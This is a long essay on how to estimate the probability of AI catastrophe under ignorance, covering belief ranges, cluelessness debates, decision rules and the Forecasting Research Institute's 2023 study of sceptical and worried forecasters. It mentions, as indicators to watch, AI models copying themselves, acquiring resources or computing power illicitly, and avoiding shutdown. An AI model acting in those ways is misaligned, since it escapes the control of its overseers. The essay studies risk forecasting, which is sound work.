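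The formula p = (1 − u)r + uq works for the die too. Half the faces are hidden, so u is 1/2, and one seen face in three has a star, so r is 1/3. If q is the share of hidden faces that you expect to have stars, then

p = 1/6 + q/2

| What you assume about the hidden faces | q | Chance of a star |
|---|---|---|
| None has a star | 0 | 17% |
| They resemble the faces you have seen | 1/3 | 33% |
| Each is a coin toss between star and blank | 1/2 | 42% |
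| All have stars | 1 | 67% |

All four answers fit the faces you have seen. The 33 per cent comes from the symmetry assumption. The 42 per cent comes from applying the principle of indifference to each hidden face, and that principle's results depend on how you divide the possibilities. If each hidden face could carry any of ten symbols, only one of them a star, the same principle gives 22 per cent.

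Turning over one hidden face narrows the range to between 2/6 and 4/6 if it has a star, or between 1/6 and 3/6 if it is blank. You could also leave the faces hidden, roll the die a few hundred times and count the stars. We can't do this for AI catastrophe, and Lohn expects that for some time our uncertainty about it will be mainly ignorance, not randomness.

### Evidence for and evidence against

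Lohn recommends two terms from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with incomplete evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, which is 1/6 for a star. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the claim, which is 4/6 for a star. The gap between them is ignorance. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

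The answers could show what a disagreement is about. In one study he cites, a group of worried forecasters put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 25 per cent, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief in extinction. The table gives his figures for both groups, the die, and an expert whom an analyst regards as only 30 per cent reliable.

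| | Sure it will happen | Sure it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Worried forecasters | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| An expert, taken at her word | 20% | 80% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| The same expert, 30 per cent reliable | 6% | 24% | 70% | 76% | 20% |

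Lohn doesn't think these are the groups' real views. If they were, the groups would disagree only about the evidence for safety and how much anyone knows, so arguing about routes to extinction would be pointless. But the worried group had been impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species wiped out a less intelligent one, which suggests that its Belief was higher.

The expert's two rows show what admitting ignorance does on this approach. Her Belief drops from 20 per cent to 6, her Plausibility rises from 20 to 76, and her probability doesn't move. It can't, because Lohn calculates it by dividing the "sure it will" figure by the sum of the two "sure" figures, which leaves ignorance out altogether. That is the symmetry assumption again. (A footnote likens ignorance to a prior of 0.5, but giving the hidden faces even odds would make the chance of a star 42 per cent, not the third that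 his formula gives.)

Lohn also combines the opinions of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, neither has evidence against catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 per cent, with a Plausibility of 100 per cent. If they instead assign the rest to safety, they contradict each other 29 per cent of the time, agree on catastrophe 3 per cent and agree on safety 68 per cent. Throwing out the contradictions gives a Belief of 3/71, about 4 per cent. Another rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 3 per cent and puts Plausibility at 32 per cent.

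The same two figures can therefore support a Belief of 4 or 32 per cent, which is a good reason to ask the extra questions and also to be wary of the method. Both calculations assume that the experts' evidence is independent, but people who study AI risk have mostly read the same papers. Lohn concedes that the rules sometimes produce paradoxes, that Belief and Plausibility also attempt to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have more practice estimating probabilities.

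### A wider range and a more cautious choice

Philosophers who replace a single credence with a range usually do so because a single number seems to imply knowledge that nobody has. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, gives the example of someone who knows the Elizabethan period and can say roughly how long a play from it is, but can't give a probability that it is exactly 16,633 words long. The suggested reply to anyone who insists on one is "What part of 'I don't have a clue' do you not understand?"

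A forecaster of AI catastrophe who knows r and u but nothing about q can say only that the probability lies between (1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u. The open-minded Bayesian who won't put a number on the catch-all is also left with a range. The table shows the forecaster's range when the listed scenarios give 20 per cent and when they give 90 per cent.

| Weight on the unconceived (u) | Listed scenarios give 20% | Listed scenarios give 90% |
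|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 18–28% | 81–91% |
| 0.3 | 14–44% | 63–93% |
| 0.5 | 10–60% | 45–95% |

Both ranges widen in both directions as each forecaster admits more ignorance, but a low estimate has more room above it and a high one has more room below. At u = 0.3, the midpoint is 29 per cent for the first forecaster and 78 per cent for the second. A forecaster who reports the midpoint is setting q to one half, so she is claiming to know something about q. The midpoint for the die is 42 per cent, which is the coin-toss answer.

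A range can still change what a person does. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard that costs 15 units would halve its chance. The expected loss is 100p without the safeguard and 15 + 50p with it, so the safeguard is worth buying if p is above 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, the forecaster doesn't buy it. Then she admits that u is 0.3 and that she has no idea about q, which puts the top of her range at 44 per cent. She also adopts a cautious rule, which is to choose the option with the smaller expected loss at the worst point in her range. At 44 per cent, her expected loss is 44 units without the safeguard and 37 with it, so she buys it. She has no more evidence of danger than before, but under the rule her decision depends on the top of her range.

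Lohn expects something like this, and says that high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policies. Whether they should do so depends on whether the policy has unknown effects of its own. If our forecaster can say only that the safeguard will multiply the chance of catastrophe by something between 0.5 and 1.5, its worst case is a 66 per cent chance of catastrophe and a loss of 81. Under the cautious rule, she should then reject the safeguard. People who want to slow AI down and people who fear the consequences of slowing it can both appeal to the worst case.

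### Two theories that predict the same year

A 2026 LessWrong essay argues that even an ideal reasoner could not use evidence to narrow such a range to one number. It calls a probability "canonical" if people with different reasonable theories would all arrive at it from the available evidence. The probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical because everyone accepts the same physics and each new observation of its orbit bears directly on the answer, even though nobody has seen that asteroid hit anything.

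According to the essay, the theories about AI are in dispute, and they mostly predict the same observations until the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. One theory might put the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI at 60 per cent, and another, on which institutions adapt, at 5 per cent. Someone who gives the first theory 90 per cent of her credence has an overall probability of about 55 per cent, and someone who gives it 10 per cent has one of about 11 per cent. If both theories predicted another year without catastrophe equally strongly, neither person should change her probability after such a year, and even a hundred of them wouldn't bring the two estimates closer.

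The essay attributes the difference in starting weights to language. Bayesians commonly give simpler hypotheses more credence, but how simple a hypothesis looks depends on the concepts you start with. If your concepts include a misaligned optimiser, you can describe a takeover in one sentence but need a page to describe institutions gradually adjusting. With other concepts, the lengths are reversed. Some news may even increase disagreement. When an AI finds many security holes in software, one person may see a weapon and another a way to fix the holes.

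The definition of AI catastrophe also causes trouble because it includes a *permanent* loss of human control. No finite history can establish that a loss is permanent, since people might recover a thousand years later. A forecaster who simulates futures and counts the catastrophes has to stop each simulation somewhere, and the stopping point affects which futures count.

A commenter replied that people on a planet no meteor had ever struck could surely work out that they were in danger if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching. The commenter argued that the world likewise already contains more than enough information about algorithms, politics and economics for an ideal reasoner to settle the question about AI. The essay's writer answered that the planet's inhabitants agree about how meteors work, and that a large amount of evidence doesn't help decide between rival theories that all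 predicted it.

This answer depends on rival theories predicting the same things, and they often don't. For example, lc observes that today's AI agents mostly accept changed instructions. If this had a 30 per cent chance under the gloomy theory and a 60 per cent chance under the hopeful one, someone who began with equal credence in both should now favour the hopeful one by two to one, and her probability of catastrophe falls from about 33 per cent to 23. The essay allows for this by saying that people can repair a theory until it fits the facts. But a theory that needed the repair deserves less credence than one that predicted the facts from the start.

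The essay's remedy is sensible even if its mathematics proves less than intended. People who disagree should pick something observable that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illicitly acquiring a large amount of computing power, and agree in advance whether seeing it should raise or lower everyone's estimate. Carlsmith's GPT-6 example asks one person to write down this kind of conditional credence, while here two opponents have to agree on it. The essay applies its argument equally to "P(utopia)" and "P(doom)", since evidence that doesn't distinguish between two theories gives no grounds for raising or lowering anyone's estimate.

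### Mirror-image consequences

The most developed objection to the symmetry assumption comes from a debate about whether anyone can know which actions do the most good. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) starts with the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. The unforeseen consequences, including everything those children do, will almost certainly be far larger than the benefit to the old lady.

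Greaves points out that unknown considerations won't cancel out, though we might hope they would. If 10,000 effects each make the world one unit better or worse at random, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero. This average imbalance grows with more effects, reaching about 800 units with a million.

But a person deciding whether to help only needs the effects to cancel in expectation, and Greaves thinks they do. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is a matching story in which not helping her does, and it would be unreasonable to give one more credence than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle of indifference is safe to use, but thinks this is clearly one of the cases.

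Complex cluelessness is different because you have some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one action would tend to be better, other reasons to think that they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving money for mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, which affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments concern different facts and have different strengths, and no sensible principle gives each side 50 per cent whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

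Many unknowns about AI are of the simple kind. An engineer might catch a cold on the day she would have noticed a dangerous bug, or on the day she would have introduced it. The arguments about whether surprises tend towards disaster are of the complex kind. The claim that first attempts usually fail suggests that they do, the claim that people have looked harder for dangers than for reassurance suggests the opposite, and nobody has a way to weigh one against the other.

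For such cases Greaves considers the idea that a rational person has a set of credences, and she offers three rules for acting on it. The forecaster's credences range from 14 to 44 per cent, and the safeguard is worth buying only if the probability is above 30. A liberal rule permits an action unless some other action is better at every point in the range, so the forecaster may buy the safeguard or not. A restrictive rule permits an action only if no other action is better at any point in the range, so it permits neither. Under a third rule, there is no fact about what the forecaster may do. Greaves says that the orthodox view, on which the forecaster should settle on one number and act on it, may be correct.

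### A balance that each discovery upsets

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), a forum post that shares its title with Greaves's paper, condenses an argument from his series of posts the year before. It addresses people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and for all time. He says that to prefer one action on those grounds, they need some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. But they can picture the consequences only coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers futures that differ enormously in value, and some futures haven't occurred to anybody. He calls this unawareness and concludes that it leaves them with no such reason for any choice. They can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion.

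DiGiovanni denies that we should treat the unknown consequences as cancelling just because we have no idea which way they point. The claim that they balance precisely is much stronger than the claim that we don't know their net direction.

He supports this with an argument about discovery. Suppose you assume that everything you haven't thought of is evenly balanced, and then you think of a new danger. This is evidence about the remaining unknowns, because there may be more dangers of the same sort, or you may have found the main one. It would be a remarkable coincidence if those two possibilities offset each other exactly, so your view of the remaining unknowns is no longer balanced.

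A commenter, Robi Rahman, thought this was excellent news, because if we can learn from discoveries which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and we aren't clueless. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions, and that it is ambiguous what the overall correction should be. He says an ambiguous correction is fundamentally different from no correction.

The discovery argument proves less than it seems to, because unknown considerations can balance today even if any discovery would upset that balance. Suppose a forecaster gives unconceived possibilities a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. She expects that finding a new danger would raise this to 30 per cent and finding a new way to avoid catastrophe would lower it to 10, and she thinks the next discovery is equally likely to be either. Her 20 per cent is the average of 30 and 10, as conservation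 of expected evidence requires.

DiGiovanni would answer that she has no grounds for "equally likely". He says in his series that it is very unclear how likely any given discovery is. If she can only say that the next discovery has between a 30 and a 70 per cent chance of being a danger, then q lies between 16 and 24 per cent. With u at 0.3 and r at 0.2, her overall probability lies between 18.8 and 21.2 per cent. This range is centred on 20 per cent, so her estimate becomes less precise but doesn't shift up or down.

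### Butterflies, black swans and a pebble

DiGiovanni lists the philosopher William MacAskill among those who think the unknown consequences cancel. In the remark DiGiovanni quotes, MacAskill is discussing how our actions change who gets born over thousands of years, and he says that the chance of doing harm cancels against the chance of doing more good than expected. This is the same kind of case as the old lady crossing the road, and Greaves agrees with him there. His remark doesn't apply to cases in which there are real reasons on both sides.

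In an older post, Nate Soares considers the probability that there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in seventy years, and the objection that some "black swan", an event nobody foresees, will make any forecast worthless. He says a forecaster can still ask how the average black swan would affect the search for a cure, and should raise the estimate if most seem likely to help and lower it if most seem likely to hinder. With no reason to think either, the forecaster should leave the estimate where it is but expect it to change more in future. This is the symmetry assumption: the effects of unforeseen events are treated as balanced unless there is reason to think they lean one way.

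Soares adds that everyone eventually has to act, and that every action is a bet. He imagines a being that threatens to destroy the world unless you name the minute by which a certain dinosaur was 50% likely to have been born. You would hate having to answer, but would give the best answer you could. DiGiovanni accepts this but denies that being forced to choose gives you a reason to believe one answer is better, since you might break the tie on other grounds.

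A small piece of evidence shows the difference between the two views. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. Suppose you give their opinion a little weight but, after a lot of thought, still have no idea whether a pause would make catastrophe more or less likely. Then the number of signatures rises to 40,000. If your credence that a pause would help was exactly 50 per cent, it is now slightly higher and you should favour a pause. If it was a range from 40 to 60 per cent, both ends go up a little, but the range still includes 50 and you are still undecided. DiGiovanni finds the second reaction more natural.

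Michael Dickens's entry in a competition for critics of DiGiovanni's argument made the shortlist published in *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). He thinks that if the number grew faster than he expected, he has learned something. In his example, Alice has two piles of heavy objects that you can't see, and she asks which is heavier. She is right-handed, so she may have put more on the right, but English speakers think from left to right, so she may have favoured the left. The piles are almost certainly unequal, yet Dickens thinks it reasonable not to expect either one in particular to be heavier. Now Alice takes a pebble from the left pile and shows it to you. If she picked an object at random from everything she has, she was more likely to pick from the bigger pile, so you have reason to think the left pile is heavier even without the pebble.

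Suppose one pile has twenty equal pebbles and the other has ten. A pebble picked at random from all thirty is twice as likely to come from the left pile if that pile is the larger one. If it does come from the left, a 50 per cent credence that the left pile is larger rises to 67 per cent. Someone who could only say "between 30 and 70 per cent" moves to between 46 and 82 per cent. Her range still includes values below 50, so she can't quite say that the left pile is more likely to be the larger one.

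A commenter objected that the pebble is strong evidence that would outweigh the earlier guesses, so it doesn't test whether they cancelled. A proper test would use something trivial, like a light wind blowing a little dust from one pile to the other. If the earlier guesses leave you at exactly 50 per cent, the dust should decide the matter. Many people will feel that it shouldn't, which is the intuition behind the range. That intuition isn't decisive, because a person can accept that the dust moves her from 50 per cent to 50.01 and still see no point in acting on such a small difference.

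Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, gives a more practical defence of single numbers, though he agrees that long-run effects are extremely unlikely to cancel neatly. DiGiovanni quotes him as saying that people make better decisions when they try to quantify things, and that forecasters who beat chance on hard geopolitical questions have earned some trust in their guesses about harder ones. DiGiovanni replies that calling those decisions "better" already assumes a precise probability distribution to judge them by. He has a point when nobody will ever see the results, but forecasts of elections and wars do get scored, and there the claim that quantifying helps is an ordinary factual one.

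### Thinking for longer

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) proposes that much of what we call unawareness is ordinary unfinished thinking, in which we have the relevant facts but haven't put them together. For example, you might know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie they provide. You might still not realize, until somebody points it out, that a campaign against beef could therefore increase animal suffering.

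Let v be your current estimate of how much better one action is than another. West assumes that it obeys the same rule as a credence under conservation of expected evidence, so that further thinking doesn't change it on average. Let R be the total of the squared changes that you expect from thinking about it for as long as you like. Then the chance that further thought would reverse your verdict is at most

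1 / (1 + v²/R)

If the action looks 10 units better and R is 100, the chance of a reversal could be as high as 50 per cent. If R is 25 it is at most 20 per cent, and if R is 4 it is at most 4 per cent. West would estimate R from how much your opinion has changed so far, assuming that people generally think of the most important considerations first. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish searches for longer if its preferred move keeps changing, and moves once its choice settles.

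Critics replied that chess programs can rely on such rules because they have practised on enormous numbers of games. West accepts that people lack comparable experience of improving the world, and that the bound would not be reassuring if a new consideration overturned your view every day. A deeper problem is that his calculation starts from one value of v and one of R, and DiGiovanni denies that we have either. The proposal shows that a person with a precise estimate can put a limit on her unawareness, but it doesn't show that she is entitled to a precise estimate. It also covers only the consequences of facts she already knows.

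### What a range can still rule out

The competition drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett report that the three judges saw promise in the winners but had not significantly changed their minds. The judges withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry. Their verdict is weak evidence because one of them was DiGiovanni, whose own position was being challenged. But the winning essays mostly accepted that credences could be imprecise and argued about what follows from that.

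Elliott Thornley took first place by arguing that even someone who gives only a range of probabilities can rule out some actions. The earlier safeguard costs 15 and halves the chance of catastrophe. A half-measure that costs 8 and cuts the chance by a fifth has an expected loss of 8 + 80p. It is worse than doing nothing when p is below 40 per cent and worse than the full safeguard when p is above about 23 per cent, so it is never the best choice. Tossing a coin between doing nothing and buying the full safeguard gives an expected loss of 7.5 + 75p, which is lower than the half-measure's whatever p is. Someone who refuses to name a single probability can therefore still be sure that the half-measure is a mistake.

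One of the judges, Jesse Clifton, liked the argument but thought that being the best choice under some probabilities was a very weak reason to choose something. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one set of probabilities and terrible under another, under which leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that under DiGiovanni's rule a clear preference disappears if even one probability in the range would reverse it. He suggested measuring how strongly the range favours each option, for example by dividing the gap between the midpoints of their expected values by the sum of their half-widths. For the forecaster at 14 to 44 per cent, expected losses run from 14 to 44 without the full safeguard and from 22 to 37 with it. The midpoints are 29 and 29.5, so the measure favours doing nothing by 0.5/22.5,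 or about 0.02, which is almost no preference. Under the cautious rule, the same range led her to buy the safeguard.

### From the value of an action to the chance of one event

All this is an argument about which actions are best, and the probability of an AI catastrophe is a narrower question. An action's total value can be positive or negative, with no obvious limit either way, so one overlooked consideration can reverse the verdict. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so even someone who can say nothing about q is left with a range exactly as wide as u, and someone who can say a little has a narrower one. If our forecaster, with r at 0.2 and u at 0.3, thinks q is between 10 and 40 per cent, her overall probability is between 17 and 26 per cent. West's R is also bounded here, because the expected sum of squared changes in a credence is at most p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for someone at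 20 per cent.

DiGiovanni doesn't think that every question leaves us clueless. He accepts our judgment about whether to eat a sandwich, because we know how sandwiches work and have eaten many safely. AI catastrophe falls somewhere between that kind of everyday question and questions about the fate of the cosmos. It is a yes-or-no event on one planet, possibly within decades, and forecasters have a scored record on questions that resemble parts of it, such as how fast AI improves and how governments respond. They have no record on what happens once machines surpass people, so a range is easier to defend there than for the other parts. A forecaster could reasonably give a single number for when such machines will arrive and a range for what they will do.

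His objection to exact balance does carry over. A forecaster who sets q equal to r because she knows nothing about unconceived possibilities is choosing one of many values that her evidence permits. Soares would say that it is still the best value to use, and DiGiovanni would say that she should decline to choose. Neither gives her a reason to move to 10 or 40 per cent, because the considerations that make her unsure whether the unknowns cancel also leave her unable to say which side they favour.

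The range view has to explain where the ends of the range come from. If choosing one number is arbitrary, choosing two seems even more so. DiGiovanni answers that the boundaries are vague, and that a range from 17 to 26 per cent only roughly describes a person's state of mind. This is fair, but it means that it shouldn't matter much whether the top is 26 or 30.

The original problem comes back when somebody asks what to do about AI, for instance whether a pause would make catastrophe less likely. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is between 14 and 44 per cent without a pause and between 10 and 40 per cent with one. If the same unknown facts decide where in each range the truth lies, and a pause takes off four points whatever those facts are, then it helps even though the ranges overlap almost completely. The overlap does matter if the pause's effect depends on the unknowns, for example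 if it helps when alignment needs more time but does harm when it hands the lead to a more reckless developer. A forecaster judging a pause therefore needs to ask which of her doubts a pause would change, and she can do that without settling on a number for the catastrophe itself.

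## Forecasters who start from different defaults, and the burden of proof

People who disagree about AI can each work out which of their own doubts matter and still end up far apart, because they assume different things about what they don't know. In an experiment in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, paid eleven people who thought AI might well destroy humanity this century and eleven who thought it almost certainly wouldn't to spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024. The 25 and 0.1 per cent in Lohn's brief come from those results.

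### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31.

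The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed under a million, or world output under a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. This is narrower than AI catastrophe because it excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but keeps plenty of people alive.

| Forecast | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
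|---|---|---|
| Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outdoes people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life miserable within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
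| Year by which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out, which they had learned from the news and not from the sceptics. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap between their forecasts.

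Different views about how capable AI will become by 2100 don't explain the disagreement either. Both groups expected very powerful AI this century, but the sceptics thought it might stay a tool, or that people or other AIs would keep it under control. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop it but not use it widely, compared with 4 per cent from the worried group.

### What would change their minds

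The participants and researchers came up with about 250 questions whose answers might be known by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the chance of a "yes" and how a "yes" would change their forecast. The researchers then used conservation of expected evidence to calculate how a "no" would change it.

One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but the median sceptic saw only a 1 per cent chance of a "yes". The median worried participant saw a 25 per cent chance of a "yes". Their probability of catastrophe would stay at about 25 per cent after a "yes" and fall to about 23 per cent after a "no". On average, the answer would close about a twentieth of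 the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

Each group would learn most from people it already trusted. The worried participants would lower their estimate to 6 per cent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, and raise it to 32 per cent if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered that question said the answer wouldn't affect them at all. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their view of AI risk. The median sceptic would move to 1 per cent if the superforecasters did, and to 0.02 per cent if they didn't. Trusting people with good judgment is reasonable, but it means that the same evidence may have to convince each group's authorities separately.

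The same news could also alarm one person and reassure another. If the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, ten participants would become more worried about AI, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change. Both groups of participants were split. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. Some worried participants would even find a "yes" on the METR question reassuring, because it would mean somebody had caught the problem in time.

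### Two defaults

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that many of the disagreements went beyond AI. The sceptics and the worried participants both accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics think it is that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. The worried participants think it is that this species will keep surviving alongside something smarter, and they point to the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived.

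The sceptics' default gives a very small chance of extinction. If humanity has survived for 300,000 years, Laplace's rule puts the chance in the next century at 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03 per cent, which isn't far below the median sceptic's 0.10 per cent. But none of those 3,000 centuries contained machines more capable than people. The extinct mammals did face a more capable rival, but they hadn't designed and trained it.

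These defaults determine how allowing for unknown unknowns changes a forecast. Suppose a sceptic and a worried forecaster agree that the scenarios on their list give a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. For futures not on the list, the sceptic puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and the worried forecaster at 60 per cent. If both decide there is a 30 per cent chance that the future isn't on their list, the sceptic's estimate falls to 14 per cent and the worried forecaster's rises to 32 per cent. If they raise the 30 per cent to 50, their estimates become 10 and 40 per cent. Although they agree about the scenarios on the list, their estimates move further apart as they admit more ignorance.

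Each default is an estimate of q, and whoever holds it has to explain why the record behind it applies to the unlisted futures.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts as bgarfinkel, thinks defaults matter most for risks that are hard to analyse, because evidence and models can't move people far from where they began. He notes that worried people sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. Asking this assumes a high starting credence that evidence has to bring down. He starts with a low credence and feels that someone has to persuade him to raise it.

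Garfinkel also suspects that people worry most about AI partly because it is so hard to study. On first hearing of a possible threat to humanity, he says, a person might reasonably give it a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster by default. If she could then study it properly, she would have about a 90 per cent chance of becoming less worried. Climate scientists can do this with models and historical records, but people who study AI have mostly analogies and abstract arguments. Garfinkel doesn't conclude that people should stop worrying about AI. If a clear view of AI would lower someone's estimate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent in nine cases out of ten, it must raise it to 91 per cent in the tenth. She can therefore be right to worry now even though she expects her worry to turn out to be misplaced.

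### What the institute has found since

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with the same people's answers the next spring. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, and their median date for AGI, 2047, is now slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. They had reason to revise their forecasts, because a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's 2022 tournament found that its experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated near-term progress, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

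People can agree about AI's abilities and still disagree about the chance of catastrophe, as the 2023 study showed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. An expert who held both median estimates and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the chance at 6 per cent, and could say in advance how much news about the pace of AI should change her estimate. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed that many people, and a similar disagreement divided the groups in 2023.

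*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into claims about definitions, facts, causes and values. It traces the disagreement about existential risk to claims about causes. If that holds more widely, the two sides want much the same outcome, and their dispute over the burden of proof is mostly about what to assume when nobody knows what causes what.

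### The person who predicts catastrophe

Many sceptics put the burden of proof on whoever predicts catastrophe, because most alarming claims turn out to be false. Someone who believed every such claim until she could refute it would spend much of her time on other people's fears. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, a worried participant in the 2023 study included the argument that predictions based on long chains of reasoning and vague concepts are often wrong.

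A record of false alarms gives a low starting probability, but not necessarily one as low as the sceptics'. If 99 out of 100 comparable alarms were false, the starting probability is 1 per cent, ten times the median sceptic's first forecast. The record is also hard to count. One sceptic cited the millennium bug, but programmers spent years repairing software before the date arrived, so nobody knows how much of that alarm was false. The claim that people will stay in charge of machines smarter than they are is also a prediction about something unprecedented, so Alexander's demand that Cowen present a case applies to it.

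### Numbers a government can't justify

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using any of these numbers in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So if a government acts on a forecast, somebody has to be able to justify that forecast to its citizens.

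Forecasters try to justify their defaults with similar past events, trends in smaller events, or theory. An insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past events is similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids that nobody has seen land, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size and physics shows how big an asteroid must be to be dangerous. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

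That leaves the forecaster's track record, the subject of their most original argument. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1 per cent. To tell confidently from their scores which is better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Somebody who habitually gives 1 per cent to one-in-a-million events will therefore look as skilled as anyone else. Unknown unknowns make matters worse, because no model gives the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is.

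Narayanan and Kapoor say high estimates carry a greater burden of evidence because people use them to argue for restricting AI. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if people used those to argue for restrictions. They place the burden on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, so a person can accept their whole argument about legitimacy and still privately put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent.

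The main objection came from a reader of the essay, who said that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no reference class or theory to support it. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. They also write that a 15 per cent chance of doom is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist. That implies a figure of about 0.015 per cent, so they too have some sense of which numbers are reasonable.

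Hickman (2024) replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting a probability on rare events can help policymakers, and that published forecasts let people see who is consistently right. This reply works well for forecasts of AI progress, which events will soon test, but less well for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them.

### Whoever wants ignorance to move the number

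Another rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who departs from the symmetry assumption in either direction, so it applies to Cowen as well as to people who compare AGI to a first rocket launch. The best argument for this rule is that it treats both sides alike, so neither can win by pointing out that the other hasn't proved anything.

A drawback of the rule is that it protects whatever estimate a person already holds. The median sceptic, at 0.12 per cent, and the median worried participant, at 20 per cent, can both apply it, admit any amount of ignorance and keep their estimates. The rule implies that "unknown unknowns" are no reason for either to move, but it doesn't show whose starting estimate is right. Each still has to defend the within-model probability, r.

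### Believing and acting

Others say that whoever would expose everyone to the greater loss should have to prove that it won't happen, just as people leave a building without waiting for proof of a fire. Several of the sceptics in the 2023 study reasoned this way. One called a 1 per cent risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that AI kills 60 per cent of humanity, since both were "too damn high".

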